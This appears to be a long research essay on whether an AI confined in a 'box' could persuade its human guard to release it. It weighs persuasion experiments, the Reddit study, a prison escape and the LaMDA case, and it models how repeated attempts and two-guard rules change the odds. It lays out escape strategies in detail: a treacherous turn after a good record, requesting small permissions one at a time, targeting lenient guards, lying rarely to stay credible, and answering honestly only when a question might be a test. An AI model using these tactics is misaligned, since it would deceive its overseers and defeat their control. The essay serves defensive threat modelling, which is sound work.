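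Part of the explanation is that people are cooperative. They said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good to them, they may have been willing to take the one the persuader preferred, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. Judged by their assigned preferences, people never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Some of the persuasion measured in the experiment was just two parties finding an option that suited them both.

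o3 would have struggled to persuade a guard who behaved like the program, answering only what the AI asked and refusing to change position when the options looked equal. The bureaucratic guard who frustrated his opponent in one of the box games played roughly this way. But this would be hard for someone to keep up for eight hours a day, and an AI that gets so little from its guard will probably also be less useful to her.

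The study has a few weaknesses. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games with real preferences, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match her survey answers, and the 94% rests on only 18 games. They also acknowledge that o3 might have failed against the program for another reason, such as poor planning or a bad fit with such an unhelpful partner.

The bigger problem is the age of the model. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a related task in which an AI must plan a series of actions that lead others to believe particular things, without talking them into it. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, completed about 80% of these tasks and did better than the human participants, although changes of context affected its performance more than theirs. Moore and colleagues' game involves questioning people rather than arranging what they see,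 so this result doesn't prove that GPT-5 would win it. But it would be unwise to design a box that relies on AIs being bad at working out what their guards think.

### What a file on the guard would add

Having a profile of the person seems, so far, to make an AI only a little better at changing their political opinions. AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues in three experiments with over 76,000 people. Tailoring messages to the individual made less difference than training a model to be persuasive or giving it good instructions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that took a different approach and found that highly customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

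By contrast, Moore and colleagues' game suggests that a little information about the listener may help a lot. With real people and real preferences, o3 won 43% of games when it had to guess those preferences and 94% when it could read the listener's survey answers. But the gain is no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back some of the games they had excluded. With assigned preferences, the improvement from 51% to 66% could have been chance.

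These findings may be compatible. Moore and colleagues built their game so that the right message depends on what one particular person knows, and giving her the wrong fact can lose the game. In political arguments, by contrast, a good fact about housing or health care will sway many different people, and a persuader who can produce 37 claims in a conversation doesn't need to know in advance which will work.

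Persuading a guard to release an AI could resemble either situation. The argument that a freed AI would cure diseases might appeal to nearly anyone, and the AI could make it without a file on the guard. But a guard also has her own reasons for refusing, and an AI that knew them could use its limited words to answer only those. A file might therefore help an AI more when its messages must be short than when it can write without a limit, though no experiment has compared the two.

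This gives some support to Babcock and colleagues' advice to keep personal information about the staff away from the AI. Doing so takes little effort and might matter. But it won't stop the guard from revealing such information herself when she explains in a friendly way why she isn't convinced, as the listeners in Moore and colleagues' experiments tended to do.

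## From a changed opinion to an opened box

The listeners in these experiments had agreed to talk, and few had much reason to hold on to their opinions about British policy. A guard, by contrast, has a rule to keep, training that explains the rule, and a warning that the AI may try to talk her out of it. Evidence closer to her situation comes from AI's record with people who never volunteered to listen, and from cases where someone persuaded a human guard to break a rule.

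### AI persuasion outside the laboratory

If any campaign or intelligence agency can now use an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater, the effects should be visible somewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for them in politics and on social media and found almost none.

His main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

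An election result is a crude way to measure this. Polls miss for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections. Simon reports that in AISI's large study of British adults, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more effective than a single fixed message, depending on the model. So the advertisements mostly tested whether AI makes campaign material cheaper, not how well it argues.

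The chatbots that some campaigns used to text voters are a closer comparison. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that means 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. The chatbot had no chance to persuade the 9,830 who didn't reply, and the figures don't include how many of the others changed their minds.

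CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used these chatbots mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to win them over. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used them because he wanted people to feel that his campaign was listening. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting industry expected AI to transform campaigning, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve. If the second group is right, the low reply rate is due to texting itself.

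Foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that use ChatGPT described five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, so none found a real audience. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one would presumably be harder to notice. The earliest cases also involved much weaker models than those of 2026. Still, the operators were motivated and willing to lie, and fluent writing didn't get them an audience.

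Linch trusts this sort of evidence more than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty, and so still rates today's AI below the median professional overall. But that rating defines persuasion very broadly, to include swaying whole populations and inventing ideologies, which a boxed AI can't do and doesn't need to do. An AI could be bad at these and still be excellent at persuading one person in conversation, in which case the rating would understate how well it could persuade a guard.

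### The Reddit study

One field experiment found the opposite of Tadepalli's pattern. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards it a "delta".

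*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. One of the accounts then posted it after a delay, usually around 15 minutes, so that the speed of the reply wouldn't reveal that a model had written it.

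The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version saw only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's earlier writing. The third version used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

| Who wrote the reply | Share earning a delta | Rank among all users | Rank among experienced persuaders |
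|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 3% | | |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Generic AI | 17% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Personalized AI | 18% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |

The 98th-percentile rank means that the AI accounts, using models that are now two years old, did better than 98% of the experienced persuaders. These were among the forum's best human arguers, and each had earned at least 30 deltas before the study began.

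The generic and personalized versions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 478 posts in the analysis. This matters for the argument about ordinary persuasion because an AI given only the reader's stated opinion did about as well as one that also had a profile.

Linch compares this result with an earlier test in which OpenAI hired people to rate GPT-4o's written arguments against human ones from the same kind of discussion. The model scored at about the 78th percentile. So laboratory tests don't always overstate how persuasive an AI is, although choosing the best of 16 drafts probably helped the Reddit accounts a lot.

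However, r/ChangeMyView is an unusually easy place to change a mind. Everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments and gives up nothing by awarding a delta, which doesn't require a full change of opinion. *Can AI Change Your View?* reproduces an exchange in which someone who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects awards a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. The researchers also had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because the posts were later deleted. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

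The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Linch lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical, but thinks its unfairness makes it more realistic, because an AI trying to take power would also cheat. A boxed AI can't pose as a human, since its guard knows what she is talking to, but it could still lie about nearly everything else.

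Nobody on the forum said they suspected these accounts were AI. Users learned about the experiment when the moderators announced it in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

### Attention comes with the job

The midterms and the Reddit study are consistent if the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have signed up to pay attention, they read long messages full of information, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their opinions very firmly. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages and usually has a few seconds to speak.

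Simon agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, an AI would persuade them for $48 to $75 each, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is modest because a campaign would still have to pay to reach people.

A boxed AI doesn't have to win the guard's attention, because reading its messages is her job. If she deleted them unread, as the voters did, the laboratory would lose whatever it built the AI to provide.

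| Setting | How the AI gets attention | How open the listener is | What agreeing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experiment | Researchers pay for it | Usually fairly open | Nothing, or a few pence |
| r/ChangeMyView | The poster asks for replies | Has invited counterarguments | Nothing |
| Campaign text | Mostly it doesn't | Varies | A vote |
| Boxed AI and its guard | The guard's duties require it | Has committed to refuse | Perhaps her job, and possibly a catastrophe |

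The failures in politics are weak evidence that a guard is safe, because they happened mostly at a stage that the AI in a box can skip. But the guard lacks the openness that made the paid volunteers and the Reddit posters easy to persuade. A guard who has to read an argument can still read it with suspicion, as an auditor reads a company's accounts.

It is harder to say whether she would keep treating the AI as an adversary. If it gives her correct and useful answers for months, suspicion will start to look like a waste of time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a trusted adviser because the AI has produced evidence of betrayal. It adds that even such an AI probably couldn't make people believe something absurd, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, and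 probably wouldn't need to.

For most guards, freeing a dangerous machine is probably closer to the absurd end of that range, while running a file for it or trusting its account of a colleague's mistake is closer to the other end.

### How far a firm guard moves

Still, suppose an AI can shift a guard's inclination to release it by as much as it shifts opinions in experiments. How much this changes her behaviour depends heavily on how firm she was to begin with. The following calculation illustrates this with imaginary guards who are much simpler than real ones.

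A laboratory hires a great many guards and trains them all in the same way. They differ in how inclined they are to release the AI, and their inclinations follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes, for example, the heights of adult women. A guard opens the box only if her inclination passes a certain threshold. If the average guard is *t* standard deviations short of the threshold, the share of guards who would open the box is

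P = 1 − Φ(*t*),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. A conversation that raises every guard's inclination by *d* standard deviations changes the share to

P = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*).

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation had an effect of *d* = 0.36 on a policy opinion.

| Distance of the average guard from the threshold | Share who release before the conversation | Share who release after it |
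|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 50% | 64% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.014% |

The conversation adds 14 releases per hundred undecided guards, and about three per hundred guards who start two standard deviations short of opening the box. Among guards who start four standard deviations short, it adds about one release per ten thousand. This more than quadruples the risk in that last group, but only to about one in 7,300.

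So a laboratory can't estimate its own risk from the average shift in an experiment alone. It would also need to know how firm its guards are, which is difficult to measure. If the true rate of release were 2.3%, a test of 100 guards with a persuasive AI would still have a 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of ending with none of them opening the box. That result therefore wouldn't prove that the guards are anywhere near four standard deviations short of opening it. Confirming a rate as low as one in 7,300 would take tens of thousands of tests.

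The calculation also understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that the conversation moves everyone equally. Suppose it moves one guard in ten by 3.6 standard deviations and the rest not at all. The average shift is still 0.36, but among guards who started four standard deviations short, about 3.4% now release the AI, roughly a thousand times the share before the conversation. If an experiment reported only the average, readers couldn't distinguish this from the harmless case in which every guard moves by 0.36.

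The box games give some reason to expect persuasion to affect some people much more than others. Some guards gave in completely and others not at all, and those who gave in hadn't expected to. An even shift of about a third of a standard deviation would hardly ever produce that result if the guards were as sure of themselves as they claimed.

The threshold also varies with what the AI asks for. An AI that can't persuade a guard to free it might ask for something smaller.

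### Prisoners who win over their guards

Sceptics often bring up prisons. Prisoners badly want to get out, they talk to their guards every day for years, and some are very charming, yet they seldom talk their way to freedom. If guards of ordinary ability can hold people of ordinary ability, the sceptics say, they could also hold an AI with ordinary skills.

The record partly supports them. New York had about 53,000 prisoners in 54 prisons in 2016. In 2015, two murderers escaped from the maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility, the first escape in that prison's 150-year history according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*.

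That escape is also the best-documented case of prisoners winning over staff. Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's inspector general, questioned more than 170 witnesses. In June 2016 she published a report of about 150 pages describing how Richard Matt and David Sweat got help from two employees.

Joyce Mitchell, a civilian, supervised the tailor shop where both men worked. The inspector general found that she had relationships with both of them and that she wrote notes to Sweat saying she loved him. Sweat said he wrote back only to "placate her". According to a USA Today story carried by the television station WTSP, the men began their plot in January 2015 and had her help almost at once. She brought in six hacksaw blades, which the officers at the front gate would have found if they had searched her bag as the rules required.

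Gene Palmer, a veteran guard, became involved in a more ordinary way. In his statement to investigators, which *NY Prison Escape* (Shapiro, 2015) quotes at length, he described trading favors with Matt. Matt gave him elaborate paintings and information about other prisoners' illegal activities. In return, Palmer bought Matt paint and brushes, moved prisoners, and let Sweat work on electrical boxes in the passage behind the cells, supposedly so that the men could cook better. He also delivered a package of hamburger meat in which Mitchell had hidden tools, but he said he didn't know about the tools or the escape plan.

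Mitchell's case looks at least partly like targeted manipulation, because the men used one employee's feelings for them. Palmer's case doesn't, because presents, small favours and useful information would work on a great many guards. His lawyer said that guards commonly tried to build some trust with prisoners, because prisoners' tips had helped staff break up fights and stabbings. Palmer therefore had a good professional reason to stay on friendly terms with Matt. A laboratory's guard has an even better reason to stay on good terms with an AI, because getting its answers is the purpose of her work.

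A guard in Yudkowsky's game must agree to the escape as a whole, but neither employee had to. Palmer agreed to a series of minor breaches and, by his own account, never realized that together they were helping the men escape. Mitchell knew about the plan and had promised to drive the getaway car, which was the largest thing the men asked of her. She backed out on the night of the escape, but they still got out.

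Colleagues and managers could have stopped the escape. Prison Legal News' *New York prison scrutinized, employees charged following high-profile escape* reports that officials were looking into Mitchell and Sweat as early as February 2015 but didn't interview the relevant witnesses. Mitchell already had a reputation for being too friendly with prisoners. Her supervisor testified that staff shortages and production pressure left no choice but to put her in charge of the shop. Sweat then spent about 85 nights outside his cell, cutting a way out. Guards should have made more than 400 checks during those nights, and a single proper check would have exposed him.

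Those 85 nights weaken the sceptics' comparison. Winning over two employees got Matt and Sweat some tools and some privacy, but they still had to cut through steel walls and pipes. Few prisoners escape, largely because a friendly guard isn't enough. An AI can leave through a network connection or on a storage device, so a favour from its guard may be enough to release it.

For a boxed AI, then, the rate of improper favours by prison staff is more relevant than the rate of escapes, and it is clearly higher. Erik Jensen, a former prisoner who had worked in the same tailor shop, told ABC News that it wasn't unusual for guards to bring forbidden items to prisoners they liked. Even after the 2015 escape had given staff a clear warning, another civilian employee at Clinton had an improper relationship with a prisoner in 2017, according to BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster in western New York.

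A laboratory has some advantages over the prison at Clinton. Matt and Sweat could meet the staff face to face, and Mitchell's attachment to them grew out of physical company that an AI on a screen can't offer. They could also choose from a large staff, and they found at least one person already inclined to bend the rules. An AI with one carefully selected guard has no such choice. The prison was also careless, and a laboratory that searched bags and followed up on complaints would have caught such a plot at several points.

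It also matters that prisoners are no cleverer than their guards and have little to offer them. Matt had paintings and gossip.

### People who have taken an AI's side

Nobody needs to imagine a person becoming loyal to an AI, because it has happened, though not yet to anyone guarding a real box.

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing the company's unreleased conversational language model, LaMDA, for biased and hateful language. Over many conversations he came to believe it was sentient. He urged Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and by his account he found it a lawyer after it asked for one. When his managers rejected his evidence, he went to the press and published an edited conversation. Google suspended him in June 2022 and dismissed him the next month, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

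Lemoine's job was to look for faults in the system. He understood roughly how it worked, and he risked his career for it, which is a far greater sacrifice than signing a petition or giving away part of £1. LaMDA was also primitive by the standards of 2026.

Lemoine's case still falls well short of a release. He published text and argued in public, but he didn't copy the model or connect it to anything. There is no good evidence that LaMDA was pursuing a goal, and his own questions often led the conversation towards its feelings and rights. He also said that his belief rested on his religious convictions. So he may largely have persuaded himself. That would make the case poor evidence of an AI's skill at persuasion, but a laboratory also has to worry about guards who persuade themselves to release an AI.

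Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted as Lemoine had. If he was one in several hundred, his reaction was rare, but much more common than opening the box unprompted in the illustration's firmest group, which about one person in 30,000 would do. Screening might exclude someone like him, but Google had presumably seen no reason to exclude him before he talked to LaMDA.

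The second case involves many more people, though each had much less power. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Some users complained as though they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned again, but the company removed it anyway.

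Unlike guards, these users hadn't committed themselves to resisting GPT-4o, nobody had warned them about it, and they wanted to keep a product they already had. The number of users also explains a lot of the campaigning. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If only 0.003% of them had become devoted enough to campaign for a model, that would still have been more than 20,000 people. One of the more useful things about a box is that it prevents an AI from reaching so many users.

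OpenAI's managers are a better match for the gatekeeper because they did have the power to decide. They reversed their decision in 2025 because customers attached to GPT-4o were unhappy, though the managers had not become attached to it themselves. Anyone who depends on the AI's answers could put the same kind of pressure on a guard's superiors, who can order her to open the box.

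## What patience and planning add to persuasion

Customers can press a laboratory to free an AI only after they have come to depend on it, which takes months. An AI that wanted their help would have to be useful for those months without asking for anything. This requires planning more than eloquence. The worry that a boxed AI might plan its way out is older than the AI-box games.

### Vinge's fast prisoner

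In his 1993 essay, Vinge based his warning about "helpful advice" on a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house with only a limited data link to their masters outside, and thinking a million times faster than those masters. He had little doubt that such a prisoner could get free over a period of years, measured in the prisoner's time.

A year for this prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. If they ask a question, the prisoner can spend ten years on the answer and have it ready in just over five minutes. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside is more than 57,000 years inside.

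The prisoner needs the foresight to work out what the masters will do with the advice, what they will do after that, and whether the door will then be open. The prisoner has no special gift for reading people. Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and he doubted that speed alone could make a mind deeper, asking whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. So the prisoner understands the masters about as well as anyone would. The masters take the advice because it is good, and other masters would take it too, so the prisoner doesn't need to find out which of them is grieving or drinks too much.

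Vinge's masters also never decide to release anybody. A guard who has sworn to refuse every request for release is well prepared for Yudkowsky's game, but not for a prisoner who never asks to be released. Suppose a laboratory asks its AI why answers take so long to reach the engineers. The AI correctly replies that two people read every message first and that using one reader would halve the delay. The laboratory takes the advice and gets its answers sooner, but the box now depends on one person's judgement.

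Speed gives the prisoner in the thought experiment more time to think, but it doesn't bring news any sooner. A sentence that takes a master ten seconds to say takes 116 days of the prisoner's time to arrive, and thinking in the meantime won't reveal that the masters are about to change the rules. This ignorance is especially damaging to long plans. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going as expected, all ten go as expected only 11% of the time. Revising the plan after every step helps a lot, but every step also gives the masters a chance to notice where the advice is heading. The AI systems of 2026 write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster.

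### What a planner does besides argue

An AI that thinks no faster than its guards could still plan, and much of what it would do is familiar from any workplace.

A patient AI could build up a good record before it lies. If it has answered correctly for six months, its guard has good reason to believe its next answer, even if that answer is a lie it has been planning. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. The guard can't rule this out from the record, because a patient dishonest AI would have the same record as an honest one.

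The AI could also ask for a little at a time. Suppose ten small permissions separate a sealed machine from one with a network connection. A guard might never grant all ten at once, but grant each one 90% of the time if asked for it on its own. She would then grant all ten 35% of the time, and more often if the AI could repeat requests she had refused. The guard at Clinton Correctional who traded favours for paintings gave way like this. A laboratory can defend against this by comparing every request with the box's original restrictions, rather than with what the guard allowed last week.

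An AI that plans ahead can also choose whom to ask and when, so if it has five guards, it doesn't have to win over the strictest. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes this idea to its limit and names the heads of AI companies as the obvious people to persuade. It argues that their job selects for people who expect AI to turn out well, and that, like everyone, they are biased towards things they helped to create. A boxed AI would normally have no contact with the chief executive, although he might well ask to try it. One reader of the essay adds that the AI could recruit a charismatic person to do the persuading.

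An AI that looks for a guard who already half agrees, or waits for a good moment to ask, is still using ordinary persuasion. A request that a laboratory would refuse in a quiet month may seem reasonable in the week after a competitor announces a better product. The AI can recognize this without knowing anything about any particular guard.

Finally, a planner can give advice whose later effects the guard doesn't foresee. Another reader of the essay wondered what an AI would do if it could persuade anyone but couldn't yet run the world without people. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that the problem of aligning AI was solved, speed up the development of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. They added that, apart from the takeover, much the same would probably happen if the problem really had been solved. A guard has this difficulty on a smaller scale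 with every design she accepts. She can test whether the design does what she asked for, but testing for everything else it might do is much harder.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Patience matters most if the AI can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

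If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI that makes one attempt with each of ten guards every working day would reach 1,000 attempts in 20 weeks.

This result assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one guard in a thousand would give in at once and the other 999 never would. The chance of success with a guard picked at random is still 0.1%, but asking the same guard a thousand times doesn't increase it. Real guards are probably somewhere in between. A guard who said no yesterday will usually say no today, but she might give in if she is tired or the AI has thought of a better argument.

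The calculation also assumes that failure costs the AI nothing. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being the one that somebody notices, and that the laboratory then shuts the AI down for good. An attempt can now end in release (0.1%), in discovery (0.999%), or in neither, in which case the AI tries again. Attempts that end in neither only postpone the outcome, so the chance that the AI ever gets out is

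P = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%,

where *q* is the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt. It stays at 9% however long the AI is willing to go on, because on average the matter is over after about 91 attempts.

Requiring two people to agree can help even more, as long as they really do decide separately:

| Arrangement | Chance of release per attempt | Chance over 1,000 attempts | What the result depends on |
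|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 0.1% | 63% | Each attempt is a fresh chance, and failure costs nothing |
| One guard, and a 1% chance that someone notices each failure | 0.1% | 9% | The laboratory stops the AI for good once someone notices |
| Two guards who decide independently | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Neither guard's decision affects the other's |
| Two guards, one of whom follows the other one time in ten | 0.01% | 9.5% | She thinks for herself the other nine times |

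The last two rows differ by a factor of almost a hundred, yet in both a second guard nearly always says no. A laboratory would have trouble telling these two cases apart by watching its staff. Guards might agree because they trust each other, because both are busy, or because the AI's advice is good and would convince any competent person, in which case a second guard doesn't help much.

Together, the two precautions reduce the AI's total chance of release to about 1%, assuming that release takes two guards, one guard goes along with the other one time in ten, and each failed attempt carries the 1% risk of discovery.

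Discovery protects the laboratory only if somebody acts on it. Managers at Clinton had heard about Joyce Mitchell months before the escape. An AI laboratory that does act might correct the fault it found and start again with a new version of the AI. If the new version is just as likely to seek release and no easier to catch, it has another 9% chance of getting out. Over ten such versions, the chance that at least one gets out is about 61%.

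Planning can also help where patience can't. Once discovery is possible, extra attempts add almost nothing to the AI's total chance of success, which depends on how *p* compares with *q*. An AI that chose its moments well enough to double its chance of success on each attempt, and worded its requests innocently enough to halve the chance that anyone noticed a failure, would raise its total from 9% to 29%. A failed plea for freedom is conspicuous, but a guard who rejects a sensible suggestion about how the laboratory should work may just think it wasn't a very good idea.

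An AI could also test its arguments where nobody outside would see the failures. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that anyone who could simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. The Reddit accounts did something like this when they picked the best of 16 drafts. Another reader thinks that choosing the right arguments is a fairly small part of persuasion, because cult leaders such as Charles Manson seem to have worked through drugs and power games. A boxed AI couldn't use drugs, which is partly a reason to expect it to persuade less well than Manson did. But the same reader thinks rehearsing on a simulation should work. The AI would need a better model of the guard than o3 seemed to have of its listeners in Moore and colleagues' game.

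### Whether slow persuasion adds up

A long campaign could work by changing a guard's mind a little every day, but the AI did poorly in the best test of this so far.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday purposes. Users' trust in the chatbot rose slightly over the first four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the users into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Its instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the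 eight weeks, one of those groups had a single conversation with a different chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

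This is partly because people rarely talk to a chatbot about anything like basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject at all. This wouldn't limit a boxed AI nearly as much, because its guard's work is about the AI, so questions about how far to trust it and what to allow it come up all the time.

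But scarcity doesn't explain everything. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was growing. The chatbot's mentions of basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Any effect may also have worn off quickly, since it looked larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey than among those who had one within a week.

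Hiding the persuasion removed most of its effect and did not fully conceal it. Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, to think it was trying to persuade them, and to say they would rather not keep using it. The open chatbot's attempts to persuade were far more obvious to users, but it still changed their minds.

These results are fairly reassuring about gradual persuasion of a guard. A laboratory can train guards to report open attempts, the kind that worked, and hidden attempts barely moved people who had no training. But the chatbot in the experiment was patient and didn't plan. It followed one fixed instruction for eight weeks and never saved its arguments for a good moment, asked for a small commitment, or changed its approach when something failed. The researchers also used an unfamiliar chatbot for the open conversation, so they didn't test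 what happens when an assistant that people have used for three months openly makes its case.

An experiment with quizzes gives a better idea of how much a good record helps. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. During the quiz, a partner in a chat window argued for one of the answers. The partner was either a person, who earned money by persuading, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

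People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human partners 59.9% of the time. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 46% of the time and humans 35%. But Claude's lead shrank by about a percentage point with every question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

The researchers also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which gave them good reason to think it unreliable. People went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. With human partners, the rate barely fell. Liu and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, but a second model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern.

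An AI that lies frequently loses credibility faster than a person who does the same, so a patient AI has reason to lie very rarely. Claude couldn't choose to do this because it was randomly assigned to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An AI that had been right a hundred times in a row would still be credible when it told its first lie. The quiz-takers also became suspicious on questions where they already knew the answer or were confident that they did. A guard can use this by mixing in questions whose answers she knows. That would catch an AI that lies carelessly, but a careful one would answer honestly whenever a question might be a test.

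### How far ahead current systems can plan

Winning over a guard might take months, so it matters how long an AI can pursue a goal without losing track of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's "50% time horizon".

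In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

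If time horizons double every four months, they would grow from 12 hours to 250 in about a year and a half, enough for about an hour of work every working day for a year. But software tasks are a poor proxy for a campaign of persuasion, because a model can check whether a program runs. An AI trying to win a guard's trust may wait weeks to learn whether a remark helped, and may never be sure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, is relevant to this difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that call for judgement. METR's researchers graded new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they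 continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

Results from work inside companies are similar. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So the best models of late 2026 can do a day or more of well-defined technical work, but are noticeably weaker when success depends on judgement, as it would in winning a guard's trust.

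These tests mostly leave out other agents with aims of their own. Meta's Cicero had to deal with such agents in 2022, when it played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Cicero planned its moves with a separate program built only for Diplomacy, whereas the general-purpose models of 2026 do their own planning.

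Andon Labs, which tests AI by letting it run businesses, gives such models a longer task in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how models starting with $500 negotiated with simulated suppliers and, in some games, competed with each other at the same location.

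| Model | Average money after a simulated year | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
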